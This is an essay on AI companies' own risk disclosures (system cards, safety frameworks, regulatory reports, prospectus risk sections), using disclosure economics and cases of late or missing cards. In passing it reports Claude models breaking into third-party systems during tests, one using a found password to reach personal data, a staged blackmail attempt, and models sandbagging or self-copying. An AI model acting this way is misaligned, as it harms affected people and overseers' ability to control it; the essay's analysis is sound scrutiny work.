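# Company-written AI risk documents: when they inform outsiders and when they steer attention

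## What the documents are and what it means to widen or narrow scrutiny

Companies that develop large AI models also write assessments of how dangerous those models are. They include long reports published when a model is released, standing policies on severe risks, files for regulators and chapters of share prospectuses. Journalists, researchers, investors and officials rely on these documents because the company controls the model before release, runs most of the tests and decides which results to share. The documents can help outsiders discover things they would otherwise miss, but they can also draw attention to the matters the company is ready to discuss. Scholars of corporate disclosure and of the news media have studied both effects in other industries for decades, and AI companies have now produced enough documents for a comparison.

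### Four kinds of document

A system card is a developer's own report on a model or product at release. The developer's staff write it, sometimes with contributions from outside testers, and post it on the company's website. It covers what the model can do, which dangers the company tested for and which safeguards it added. Many people call it a model card, and the companies mix the terms too. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 lists among its corrections a change from "model card" to "system card" on page 13. Anthropic has also published a *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model that the public could not yet use.

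System cards began as voluntary documents, but the law now requires some of them. *California Senate Bill 53* (SB 53, 2025) requires a developer to publish a "transparency report" by the time it releases a frontier model. A system card meets this requirement. A model counts as "frontier" only if its training, including any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, took more than 10^26 computing operations. Under SB 53, developers can choose whether to publish a report for a model below that threshold.

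A safety framework is a company policy that isn't tied to any one release. A company uses it to name the severe risks it tracks, set thresholds and state what it will do when a model reaches them. Anthropic published the first well-known one in 2023, and other large developers followed. SB 53 now requires a frontier developer with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a framework, review it every year and explain any material change within 30 days. The public, officials and the company's own staff can all hold the company to it. The framework also shapes the system card, since much of a card consists of tests for the framework's thresholds. The contents list of *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a review of Anthropic's November card, places the tests under Anthropic's framework directly after the summary of training.

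Model reports go to officials. Companies that have signed the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI must give the EU's AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report before they put a model on the market, as the law firm BCLP explains in *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Signing is optional, but the underlying legal duties are mandatory and have applied to new models since August 2025. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) dates the Commission's power to enforce them from August 2026. The Code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) covers models with "systemic risk" but not the products built around them, so a model report can have a narrower subject than a system card. The public may see the whole report, a summary or nothing. In California, large developers similarly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary,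 normally every three months, of the catastrophic risks from their own internal use of their models, and the law exempts those summaries from public-records requests.

Anthropic's Risk Reports, which it began publishing in 2026, fit none of these types neatly. They appear between releases and cover several models at once, including some the company has not released.

The risk factor section is by far the oldest form. Executives and lawyers write it for investors when a company first sells shares to the public, and again in later annual reports. US securities law requires it. The rule, reprinted by National Law Review, calls for the material factors that make an investment "speculative or risky", each under a heading that describes it. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) revised the rule in *Modernization of Regulation S–K Items 101, 103, and 105* (2020), partly in the hope of making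 these sections shorter and less generic. But *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that the section in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26, has 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing. It fills 93 pages (CBS News, *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*). The cover page carries the standard notice that no regulator has passed on the text's accuracy or adequacy, though readers sometimes assume that the SEC has vetted it.

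### From a few pages to a few hundred

The system card grew out of academic work on fairness. In January 2019, Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and seven co-authors proposed a standard information sheet for trained models in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*. In *AI System Disclosures* (2024), the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) listed what such a sheet should contain: the uses the developer intends or can predict, performance for different groups of people and in different settings, the training and test data, and ethical caveats. The list includes nothing about weapons or loss of control.

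In February 2022 Nekesha Green and colleagues at Meta argued that one sheet per model gives an incomplete picture, because products combine several models. An image classifier may help flag harmful posts in one system and recommend content in another. They called their broader document a system card. OpenAI used the same name that year for a report on its image generator DALL·E 2, and in March 2023 for one on GPT-4. It later told NTIA that it preferred to report on systems because a model's effects depend partly on who gets access, what the rules of use are and how the company watches for abuse.

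GPT-4 also marked a change in what developers were willing to disclose. OpenAI declined to give the model's size, hardware, training compute, dataset construction or training method, but the system card in the same publication described how outside experts had probed the model for dangerous uses. A reader in 2023 therefore learned a good deal about the risks OpenAI had looked into, but less about how it had built the model than the 2019 outline would have provided. Meta moved the same way within months. Its card for the first LLaMA model gave the share of training data from each source (67% from one web collection), while its card for Llama 2 mentioned only a new mix of publicly available data. NTIA complained that readers could not tell whether such gaps were due to obfuscation or ignorance.

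Meanwhile, the cards got longer. Google's card for PaLM 2, the model behind its Bard chatbot in 2023, filled pages 91 to 93 of a technical report. The June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 ran to 319 pages, according to *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* by Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), who reviews each major card at length and admitted to skipping parts of this one. A review of the next version, *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, says that its card is more than 200 pages long, "as per usual". Errors are hard to avoid at this length, and two days after release, Anthropic noted in its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 that it had corrected several figures that had the wrong model's name on them.

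Some of the growth comes from new subjects. The November 2026 card covers biological threats, cyberattacks, how the model behaves when it works unsupervised, covert influence campaigns, attempts by third parties to hijack the model with hidden instructions, and the model's possible welfare. But a long card can still leave out basic facts. In December, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), published the company's pretraining loss over time in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, an article on the company's website. Pretraining loss is a standard measure of how well a model predicts text before its later training, and Kaplan remarked that labs rarely share such data.

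### Who reads them, and what for

Readers of AI risk documents want different things, and Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026), in *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, doubt that any single report can satisfy them all. (Wallace works for Partnership on AI, which publishes its own recommendations on disclosure.) Investors want to know what could hurt the company's finances, so they can decide whether to hold its shares and at what price. Officials want to know the effects on society, so they can make and enforce rules. Civil society groups look for harm to the people whose interests they defend. Researchers need enough detail to repeat a test or find its flaws. Allison-Hope and Wallace point out that benchmark scores useful to a researcher or a customer mean little to most investors.

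Customers, such as hospitals and software firms, can use a card to choose between models and to decide what checks to add before they rely on one. Journalists have the least time but reach the most people. They can turn a paragraph on page 140 into a national story, take it to an independent expert, or ask the company a question it would prefer not to answer. People outside all these groups have more trouble using the cards. Researchers at Berkeley told NTIA that long cards, though important, were not serving users or the people whom AI systems affect.

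A company can describe the same events very differently to different readers. In the summary of its card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic harm from misaligned behavior from "very low" to "low", citing recent disclosures about incidents in cybersecurity tests. A few weeks later, it told investors in its prospectus that four Claude models had broken into real third-party systems during such tests, very probably the same incidents. In one case, Mills reports, a model used a password it had found to gain administrator access, changed settings and opened an individual's personal information. Anthropic added that it had found no sign of the models pursuing goals of their own. Safety researchers who read the card will ask whether "low" is still accurate, while the prospectus will lead investors to think about possible lawsuits.

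Regulators can ask for more than either of them sees, though the law does not always state what companies must hand over. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, found that neither SB 53 nor the EU Code specifies what a company should disclose about the models it uses internally. They propose some facts to disclose, such as the share of changes to the training process that a human expert reviews. They also note that disclosure leaves a record that anyone, not just a regulator, can use to check the company's later claims and conduct.

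### Breadth, depth and the missing comparison

A document widens scrutiny if outsiders use it to pursue questions or reach findings they otherwise could not, including findings unwelcome to the company. It narrows scrutiny if it draws outsiders' attention to the questions the company chose and away from others they would have asked. Breadth is the number of questions outsiders pursue, and depth is how far they get with each.

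Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report is a clear example of widening scrutiny. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, the company described two models in it, called Model 1 and Model 2. Model 2 was somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, and Anthropic meant it for internal use only. Outsiders can hardly question a company about a model they do not know exists.

Outsiders can do more with a document if they can check it. A verifiable disclosure is a statement that a company may withhold but cannot falsify without being found out. A benchmark score for a model on public sale comes close, since any customer can rerun the test. Cheap talk is a statement that a company gives up nothing by making and that the audience cannot check, such as an assurance that the company takes safety seriously. Much of a system card falls between the two. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier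 AI Auditing*, note that public information rarely lets a reader establish the exact conditions of a test, or whether the company softened or withheld bad results.

Three terms from media research describe how attention moves. Agenda-setting is influence over which issues an audience thinks are important, rather than what it thinks of them. A company whose card prompts a week of articles about blackmail by AI models has set the agenda, even if every article is hostile. Framing is presenting an issue so that one definition, cause or remedy stands out. If a company describes a model's break-in as the result of a poorly isolated test, readers will want better isolation, but if it describes the same event as a failure of control, they may want the model withdrawn. An information subsidy is ready-made material that makes a story quicker and cheaper for a journalist to produce. A card with charts,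 quotable passages and a summary is a large subsidy, because an independent investigation of the same model could take weeks.

A single document can add depth and reduce breadth, because reporters who spend time on an interesting story that is easy to report have less time for other subjects. Suppose five reporters cover AI and would otherwise spend release week on electricity use, copyright, children, layoffs and biological weapons, one subject each. Then the company publishes forty vivid pages on how its model deceived its testers, and four of the five write about that instead. Readers learn far more about deception than they would have, but four other subjects lose their reporter, even if nobody has lied and the coverage is excellent.

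METR, a nonprofit that independently measures what AI models can do, examined one part of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. Anthropic had judged the risk that its models would automate research and development to be very low. METR's reviewers found that this judgment rested mainly on a survey of 16 Anthropic staff, because most of the formal tests had become too easy for the models. Without the report, outsiders could have tested the model but could not have examined the company's reasoning, so the report added depth to their scrutiny, in a way that was awkward for Anthropic. However, the reviewers were still examining a section that Anthropic had written. Whether this reduced the breadth of scrutiny depends on what they would otherwise have done with the time. METR was already running its own measurements of how long a task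 Claude models could complete, so the report probably did not divert the reviewers much from their other work.

The test compares what outsiders did when they had the document with what they would have done without it. Comparing the document with an ideal one gives a different and usually harsher answer. Suppose a company leaves its training data out of a card. If outsiders had no other way to learn about the data and would not have pursued the matter, the card has failed to widen scrutiny of the data but has not narrowed it. It narrows scrutiny only if someone who would otherwise have asked about the data does not ask because of the card. Counting articles about a card doesn't show whether it widened or narrowed scrutiny, since a hundred articles may add to existing coverage or may replace a hundred on other subjects.

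Nobody can observe how much scrutiny there would have been without the document, so the evidence has to be indirect. One can look at releases where the company published little, as when Google issued a card for PaLM 2 but none for the Bard service itself, though companies that publish little tend to differ in other ways. One can also look at what people were working on before the document appeared. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, compared the prospectus with a register of 103 AI risks he had assembled with the charity Oxfam. He found that Anthropic mentioned overreliance on AI once and the loss of human skills not at all, and that other harms appeared as possible costs to the company. He has an interest in promoting his register, but he brought his own list of questions to the filing and kept to it, whereas a reader without such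 a list has only the company's headings as a guide.

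## Why a company reports bad news or stays silent

Economists who studied disclosure around 1980 concluded that if readers think carefully about what silence implies, almost every company will publish its test results, including most companies with poor results, even when the law doesn't require it. In practice many companies stay silent anyway, and their reasons help explain why some AI companies publish their safety documents late or not at all.

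### How silence gives a company away

In *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (2008), Milgrom imagines an investor considering newly issued shares. The company's officers present an audited financial statement, an earnings forecast that their bankers have reviewed and an impressive demonstration of new technology. All of it may be true, but the investor still has to guess what the officers left out. Two 1981 papers, Sanford Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* and Milgrom's own *Good News and Bad News*, had already concluded that a sensible buyer assumes the worst about whatever the seller leaves out.

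Suppose a test grades the safety of each company's model from 1 to 5, and each grade is equally likely. A company knows its own grade and can publish it or say nothing, but it can't publish a false one. Readers know all this, and each company wants them to think its grade is as high as possible.

If every company stays silent, the readers' best guess about each of them is the average grade, 3. A company with a 5 does better by publishing, so it publishes. Readers then know that no silent company has a 5, and their guess falls to 2.5, the average of the grades from 1 to 4. That gives a company with a 4 a reason to publish. The guess falls to 2, and a company with a 3 publishes. It falls again to 1.5, and a company with a 2 publishes. Only companies with a 1 are left, and readers now know what their silence means. These companies get a 1 whether they publish or not. (A company with a 4 would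 have gained by publishing at the very start. Taking the grades one at a time just makes the steps easier to follow.)

Economists call this process unraveling. If it worked for AI companies, nobody would need a law to make them publish system cards, since readers' suspicion would be enough. But it depends on a lot of assumptions:

- The company has a result, and readers know that it has one.
- Publishing costs the company nothing.
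- Readers would find out if the company published a false result.
- Readers notice the silence and draw the right conclusion from it.
- There is only one grade, and everyone agrees that a higher one is better.
- The company cares about what readers think of it now.

Real markets often don't meet these conditions. Jin, Luca and Martin (2015) point out in *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* that many restaurants did not post their hygiene grades until the law required it, and that many universities publicized only the rankings they did well in. AI companies don't meet all the conditions either. A system card covers dozens of tests, so a company can publish some results and leave out others, and outsiders can check only part of what it publishes. But even when each company has a single honest grade to disclose, unraveling can stop well before it reaches the companies with the lowest grades.

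### When a company may have nothing to report

A company may stay silent because it has no results to report. Ronald Dye's *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) and Woon-Oh Jung and Young Kwon's *Disclosure When the Market Is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers* (1988) show what happens when readers can't rule this out.

Suppose quality is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1. With probability p, a company has a test result and knows its quality. Otherwise it has no result and cannot prove that it has none. Companies with results above some threshold t publish them, and all other companies stay silent.

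The silent companies are then a mixture. A share 1 − p of all companies has no result, and their average quality is 1/2. A share p × t has a result below the threshold, and their average quality is t/2. Readers can't tell them apart, so they give every silent company the average of the mixture:

((1 − p) × 1/2 + p × t × t/2) / ((1 − p) + p × t)

A company whose result is exactly t must do equally well by publishing and by staying silent, so this average must equal t. Multiplying out gives pt² + 2(1 − p)t − (1 − p) = 0, and the positive solution is

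t = (√(1 − p) − (1 − p)) / p

If p = 0.75, 75 of every 100 companies have a result, and the threshold is 1/3. Of those 75, 50 publish and 25 hide a result below 1/3. The other 25 companies have no result, so half of all companies are silent, and half of the silent ones are hiding a result. Readers estimate the quality of every silent company at 1/3. This is right on average, because the companies without results average 1/2 and the ones hiding a result average 1/6. But it overrates the companies that are hiding a result and underrates those that have none.

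The outcome depends heavily on how likely readers think it is that a company has tested its product:

| Chance that a company has a result | Lowest result it publishes | Share of companies that are silent | Share of silent companies hiding a result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36% | 0.44 | 80% | 20% |
| 75% | 0.33 | 50% | 50% |
| 96% | 0.17 | 20% | 80% |
| 99% | 0.09 | 10% | 90% |

When testing is rare, a company can hide bad results by staying silent, because readers can't tell whether it has tested at all. Once nearly every company tests, few stay silent, and readers think badly of those that do. An AI company that says "we tested the model thoroughly" but gives no results has therefore given up its best excuse for silence, which is that it had no results to report.

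A company that never runs a test can honestly say it has no result. Whether it gains by avoiding the test depends on whether it may withhold a bad result. In the example with p = 0.75, a company that tests in private can publish any result above 1/3 and withhold the rest. Readers will then rate it 5/9 on average, compared with 1/3 if it never tests, so the test is worth running if it costs little. If the company must publish whatever it finds, readers know that a silent company has no result, and they rate it 1/2. A company that tests can also expect 1/2 on average, so it gains nothing from the test, and even a small cost is a reason not to run it. Steven Matthews and Andrew Postlewaite analyzed this problem in *Quality Testing and Disclosure* (1985). A rule that forces companies to publish their results can leave readers with fewer results, unless it also forces companies to test.

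Safety frameworks can create a similar problem. If a company has promised to delay a model that reaches some threshold, a test showing that the model has reached it hurts the company even if the result stays private.

### When publishing is expensive

Robert Verrecchia's *Discretionary Disclosure* (1983) gives another reason for silence, which applies even when readers know that every company has a result. Suppose publishing costs c, on the same scale as quality. If companies with quality below a threshold t stay silent, readers assume each has the group's average quality, t/2. A company at the threshold gets t − c by publishing and t/2 by staying silent. These are equal when t = 2c, so every company with quality below 2c stays silent.

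If c is 0.1, the bottom fifth of companies stay silent and readers rate each of them 0.1. If c is 0.3, the bottom 60% stay silent, including a company with a quality of 0.55, which is better than average. If c is 0.5 or more, nobody publishes. In *Essays on Disclosure*, his later survey of the field, Verrecchia (2001) judged that the most compelling cost was giving away proprietary information. OpenAI cited competition when it declined to describe how it had built GPT-4. But a company with a mediocre safety result may stay silent for the same reason, and an outsider has trouble telling whether that is why.

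Public backlash can also be a cost of publishing. In Verrecchia's sense, the cost is whatever the company suffers beyond readers lowering their opinion of a model because its results are poor. If two companies' models have the same flaw, and only the company that reports it gets a week of hostile headlines, those headlines are a cost of publishing. Anthropic had some experience of this in May 2025, after it reported that Claude Opus 4 had attempted blackmail in a staged test. When worse results bring worse headlines, the companies with the most important things to report have the strongest reason to keep quiet.

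Some reasons for silence are also temporary. Verrecchia notes that proprietary information loses its value with time, so a company may withhold something now that it will be willing to publish later. Preparing a card also takes staff time, and finishing it before release may delay the model while competitors release theirs. The company can avoid that delay by publishing the card a few weeks after the model. The simple disclosure models include only publishing and silence, but an AI company may find publishing late more attractive than either.

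### Readers who are too easy on silence

In both models, readers interpret silence correctly on average. Jin and colleagues tested whether people do this with 324 participants, mostly undergraduates, at Harvard Business School. In each of 45 rounds, a computer paired participants anonymously and gave one of them, the sender, a secret number from 1 to 5. The sender could report the true number or say nothing, and the other participant, the receiver, then guessed it. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, and senders earned more when the receiver guessed high. Everyone knew that the sender always had a number and couldn't lie about it, so neither Dye's excuse nor Verrecchia's cost applied.

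If unraveling were complete, every sender with a 2 or higher would have reported it. Senders with a 4 or a 5 reported it more than 90% of the time, and those with a 3 more than 80%. But those with a 2 reported it only 44.5% of the time, and those with a 1 11%.

Senders with a 2 had good reason to stay silent when receivers got no feedback. Receivers who saw no report guessed about 2.2 or 2.3 on average, so these senders earned slightly more by hiding their number. The 'true average of the unreported numbers was only 1.7 or 1.8. When the economists later asked players what they had expected, senders had a fairly accurate idea of how receivers would guess, but receivers were worse at predicting senders. Receivers who had played without feedback thought that about 27% of senders with a 2 had reported it, but about 42% had, so they overestimated the numbers that silent senders were hiding. Even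 people who had played both roles hid low numbers as senders and then, as receivers, guessed too high when other senders stayed silent.

Some groups received feedback after every round that included the true number. The table compares their guesses about silent senders with the other groups' guesses.

| Group | Rounds 1–15: average guess | Rounds 1–15: true average | Rounds 31–45: average guess | Rounds 31–45: true average |
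|---|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback, fixed roles | 2.33 | 1.81 | 2.18 | 1.59 |
| No feedback, changing roles | 2.46 | 1.88 | 2.09 | 1.67 |
| Feedback, changing roles | 2.19 | 1.90 | 1.50 | 1.46 |

With feedback, receivers had almost stopped overestimating silent senders' numbers by the last 15 rounds. Senders adjusted too, and by the end most hid only the worst numbers. Without feedback, the receivers' error was still large after 45 rounds.

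Other remedies did much less. Some players made one more decision for ten times the usual stakes, and receivers lost about the same share of their possible earnings as before. The economists also showed some groups how often senders had reported each number, then had them play five more rounds. In an early account on VoxEU, they wrote that this information improved the guesses and that providing it might be a realistic policy, but in the 2018 revision of their paper they reported no significant improvement. People seem to learn to distrust silence by repeatedly finding out what senders had withheld, and a general warning seems to be a poor substitute.

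AI risk documents give readers few chances to learn this way. A customer can quickly discover that a model writes bad code, but a reader may never find out whether an unpublished test showed that the model could help make a biological weapon. New flagship models also come out only a few times a year, so 45 rounds would take a long time. But the students in the experiment had to judge silence on their own, while the public has journalists and researchers to point out a missing card. A few suspicious experts might make up for many trusting readers, if those readers hear from them and care.

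Professional critics don't entirely solve the problem. Jin and colleagues cite research by Alexander Brown, Colin Camerer and Dan Lovallo, who found that films studios withhold from critics before opening tend to be worse. Audiences don't fully take this into account, although any newspaper reader could notice that the reviews were missing.

### Lawsuits, watchdogs and the timing of bad news

A company that expects bad news to come out anyway still has to decide when to announce it. Douglas Skinner, in *Why Firms Voluntarily Disclose Bad News* (1994), studied the earnings announcements of 93 NASDAQ companies between 1981 and 1990. When quarterly earnings were far below expectations, managers had warned investors beforehand about 25% of the time. They had commented in advance of fewer than 10% of other earnings announcements. Skinner suggested that managers were afraid of lawsuits. Shareholders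 often sue after a sudden fall in the share price and claim that managers knew what was coming. An early warning makes the fall less sudden and the claim harder to prove. Managers may also have wanted to keep the trust of analysts, who dislike surprises.

In *Do Managers Withhold Bad News?* (2009), S. P. Kothari, Susan Shu and Peter Wysocki found signs that managers do the opposite and delay bad news. When companies changed their dividends or issued earnings forecasts, share prices fell further on bad news than they rose on good news. The researchers explain this by suggesting that managers let good news out early, so investors already know much of it by the time of the announcement, but hold back bad news for as long as they can. The evidence is indirect, since the researchers saw the prices and not what managers knew at the time, and investors might simply react more strongly to bad news.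 But it fits with Skinner's numbers better than it first appears to, because even in his sample, managers gave no warning before about three quarters of the large disappointments.

Companies report quarterly earnings on a fixed date, so a manager can hide a bad quarter for a few weeks at most. Most AI safety results have no such date. If a test goes badly, the company can change the safeguards and rerun the test, hoping for a better result to report. This may be good engineering, but outsiders then learn of the problem late or see only the repaired version. California's SB 53 partly addresses this by requiring a transparency report by the time a frontier model is released. It does less for models that a company keeps for its own use.

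Campaign groups and other watchdogs that check companies' statements against their conduct should make hiding bad news riskier. Thomas Lyon and John Maxwell showed in *Greenwash* (2011) that watchdogs can also make companies say less. In their model, a company can report its environmental successes and keep quiet about its failures, but an activist group may investigate and punish it for the omission.

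The same thing could happen to an AI company. Suppose its tests show strong protection against misuse by terrorists but weak protection against hackers who take control of the model. Publishing only the strong result would gain it 3 points of reputation, publishing both would lose it 1, and silence would change nothing, so it publishes only the strong result. Then a watchdog begins checking cards for omissions, and the company expects to lose 5 points if it keeps leaving out the weak result. Publishing only the strong result would now lose it 2 points overall, and publishing both would still lose it 1, so it publishes neither, and the public knows less than it did before the checks began.

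In Lyon and Maxwell's model, this happens only under certain conditions, and it depends on readers accepting that a silent company may not know its own results. They saw a case for encouraging companies to adopt internal systems for managing their environmental effects, because a company that clearly measures its pollution can't easily claim ignorance.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, gave watchdogs an opportunity of this kind in August 2025. According to *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article in the newsletter Model Republic, xAI published a safety framework that ruled out releasing any model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty under pressure. A week later it released a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, with a score of 71.9%. AI Lab Watch, which follows the safety practices of AI companies, noticed the contradiction, as Drew,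 in *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model*, reported. The watchdog could do so because xAI had put a number in its policy and had also documented the model's score. A company with a vague policy and no published score would have been much harder to catch, and other companies' lawyers may have noticed that too.

### Late and missing AI documents

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 and called it its most capable model yet, but didn't publish a model card. At the White House in July 2023, Google had promised reports on all major public models more powerful than the existing best, and it had made similar promises to the G7 and at a summit in Seoul. *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) reports that a spokesperson said on April 2 that Google had tested the model before release and that documentation was "forthcoming". A week later,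 Google still hadn't published it. Google also didn't answer when asked whether it had given the model to British or American government testers.

Outsiders disagreed about what the silence meant. The newsletter Transformer wrote that without a card "we have no idea if Google actually did any safety evaluations". As in Dye's model, outsiders could not tell whether Google had bad results or none. Google said it had run the tests, which made it less likely that it had no results and should have made a careful reader more suspicious about what the results were. But the company also promised a report soon, which offered a third explanation, that staff were still writing it.

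The six-page card for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came out three weeks after the model. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called it "meager" and noted that it lacked important results, including those from attempts to trick the model into giving instructions for biological weapons. *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) reports his guess that Google might not have finished its safety tests, or might have decided to hold back the results until it considered the model fully released. Google was still calling Gemini 2.5 Pro a "preview", although it had made the model widely available to American college students. The company said that any suggestion it had broken its commitments was "inaccurate" and that a longer report would follow.

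Google added that it would publish a fuller safety report "once per model family". Bankston worried that this would leave out specialized versions, which can behave quite differently from the original. The policy also benefits Google, because if it published a full report with every version, people would come to expect one, and it would have to explain the first version without one. Jin and colleagues mention a theory by Michael Grubb that a company may hold back even good news to avoid creating such expectations.

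The argument continued well after the card appeared. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025) reported that 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter in August. The letter, published by the campaign group PauseAI, accused Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul commitments and asked for a timetable for future reports. A spokesperson told TIME that Google was keeping its commitments and that outside testers, including the UK's AI Security Institute, had checked Gemini 2.5. In April, Google had not answered the question about British testers.

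OpenAI handled a missing card differently. It launched GPT-4.1 on April 14, 2025, and had not published a safety report by the next morning. According to a TechCrunch article excerpted by AllSides (2025), a spokesperson said this was because GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model". Kahn and Nolan explain that OpenAI's reasoning models beat it on many benchmarks. On a strict reading, this also put it outside the White House promise, which covered only models more powerful than the existing best. But OpenAI had advertised GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o, and the company's tests of GPT-4o had found some risks, though below the level at which it would have withheld the model. Without a report, readers couldn't tell whether GPT-4.1 had crossed that level.

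OpenAI eventually published some numbers in May, when it added GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT and opened a web page for safety results, which it promised to update regularly. VentureBeat reported that GPT-4.1 resisted manipulative prompts written by people very well, scoring 0.96. But it scored only 0.23 on StrongReject, an academic test of resistance to such attacks, behind o3 and the small, cheap GPT-4o-mini. A developer choosing a model in April would have wanted to know that, so "not a frontier model" was a poor guide to whether the results mattered. Still, one weak score doesn't show that OpenAI stayed silent in order to hide it.

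xAI's release of Grok 4 in July 2025 is the closest of these cases to plain silence. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, asked xAI whether a card existed or would appear, and got no answer. Some critics had concluded that the company ran no safety tests. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, denied this and said that it had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no results. His reply cleared xAI of one charge and strengthened another. If the company had run no tests, its silence would have told readers nothing about the model's dangers, whereas a company that has results and won't share them invites the suspicion that they are bad.

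Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called the release "reckless" and asked what tests xAI had run, whether it had done them properly and whether the results called for more safeguards. Boaz Barak of OpenAI also objected and, according to Futurism, pointed out that even the Chinese company DeepSeek normally published such documents. Both men work for competitors that publish cards, so they had an interest in making xAI's silence look bad, though that doesn't make them wrong. In the theory, the companies with something to show are the ones that teach readers to suspect the others.

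xAI was much quicker to respond to problems that anyone could see. Users found that Grok 4 sometimes searched for Elon Musk's opinions before answering political questions. The company explained the behavior publicly, changed the instructions it gives the model and posted the details online. Its *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) is dated August 20, about six weeks after the release.

By 2026 outsiders had become better at spotting gaps. In February, Google updated Deep Think, a version of Gemini that spends longer on hard problems. According to the Model Republic article, Google first referred people who asked about safety to its evaluation of the previous model. When they asked again, it said additional tests had confirmed that the model was safe to launch. A week later it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, which suggested that Deep Think had already been using a new model. If so,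 the public had used that model for seven days with only its predecessor's evaluation to go by. Google's silence was hard to notice because it had a document to point to.

The same month, a watchdog accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 with its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. Fortune (2026) reported that a violation could cost the company millions of dollars and that the case might become the first test of the law. OpenAI said it was "confident in our compliance". Critics of Gemini 2.5 Pro had only been able to cite promises, not a law. A possible fine makes it more expensive for a company to stay silent or ignore its own policy, regardless of what readers think.

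In all these cases, reporters, campaigners, policy experts and researchers at rival companies noticed. They drew roughly the conclusions they should under the theory, and they usually got some reply. It is less clear that their suspicion hurt the companies much. Nolan and Kahn's articles on Gemini and Nolan's on Grok 4 mention no customer or investor who changed plans because a card was missing. Unraveling happens only if the people whose money or approval the company wants are suspicious too, and most of them seem to have judged these models by using them.

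Reporters also asked about the missing cards. They wanted to know whether the company had run its tests, whether it had broken a promise and when the document would come. These are good questions, and a reporter without technical training can pursue them by comparing a release date with a pledge. But they concern the company's conduct, and outsiders learned little from the answers about what the model could do. For example, knowing that the Gemini 2.5 Pro card was three weeks late didn't help anyone judge whether the model could help with a biological attack.

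Outsiders could tell that these cards were missing because the companies had released the models publicly and had promised documents. But when a company says nothing about an internal model, as with Anthropic's Model 2 before August 2026, outsiders have no such reason to suspect that anything is missing.

Documents for public models have since become longer and more regular. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, has separate parts on biological and other weapons, cyberattacks, independent outside testing and the possibility that a model deliberately does badly on tests. The April 2025 model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro was six pages long in total. Critics complained between the two publications, but SB 53 and the EU's rules also came into force, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from readers' suspicion.

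Legal duties haven't ended silence either. EU law requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. When the EU's enforcement powers began in August 2026, the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin had assessed 39 summaries and listed 20 as missing (*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*). The lab also compared the published summaries with current lawsuits over AI training and found that none mentioned any of the data sources in dispute.

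## Choosing which risks to test and report

A company decides much of what a system card will cover when it chooses the dangers and thresholds for its safety framework, before anyone tests the model. Staff then pick tests that should show how close a new model is to each threshold. The company can also test for dangers outside the framework, but those results don't change what its own rules require.

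### How a danger gets on the list

In its April 2025 article *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI listed five conditions for tracking a danger: it must be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either very fast or impossible to undo. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself met the conditions, so OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks these three dangers.

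These conditions exclude dangers that nobody knows how to measure, however bad they might be, and large harms that build up slowly across millions of people, such as a gradual loss of skills. OpenAI keeps a separate list of "research categories" for some dangers that don't yet qualify, including models that deliberately do badly on tests, models that copy themselves without permission, and nuclear and radiological weapons.

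The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) uses a panel of outside experts to grade AI companies twice a year. One panelist complained that even the best companies offered "no discussion of how risks are chosen". This is a little unfair to OpenAI, which published its conditions for choosing risks, but words like "plausible" and "new" leave the company plenty of room for judgment.

The leading companies' lists overlap heavily. The table compares OpenAI's with Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*.

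| Danger | Anthropic (version 3.4, July 2026) | OpenAI (version 2, April 2025) | Google DeepMind (version 3.1, April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Tracked, with a separate threshold for novel weapons | Tracked | Tracked, along with nuclear and radiological weapons |
| Cyberattacks | Tested, but without a formal threshold in 2025 | Tracked | Tracked |
| AI that speeds up AI research | Tracked | Tracked | Tracked |
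| Models acting against their developer's wishes | Assessed in Risk Reports | Partly covered by research categories | Tracked |
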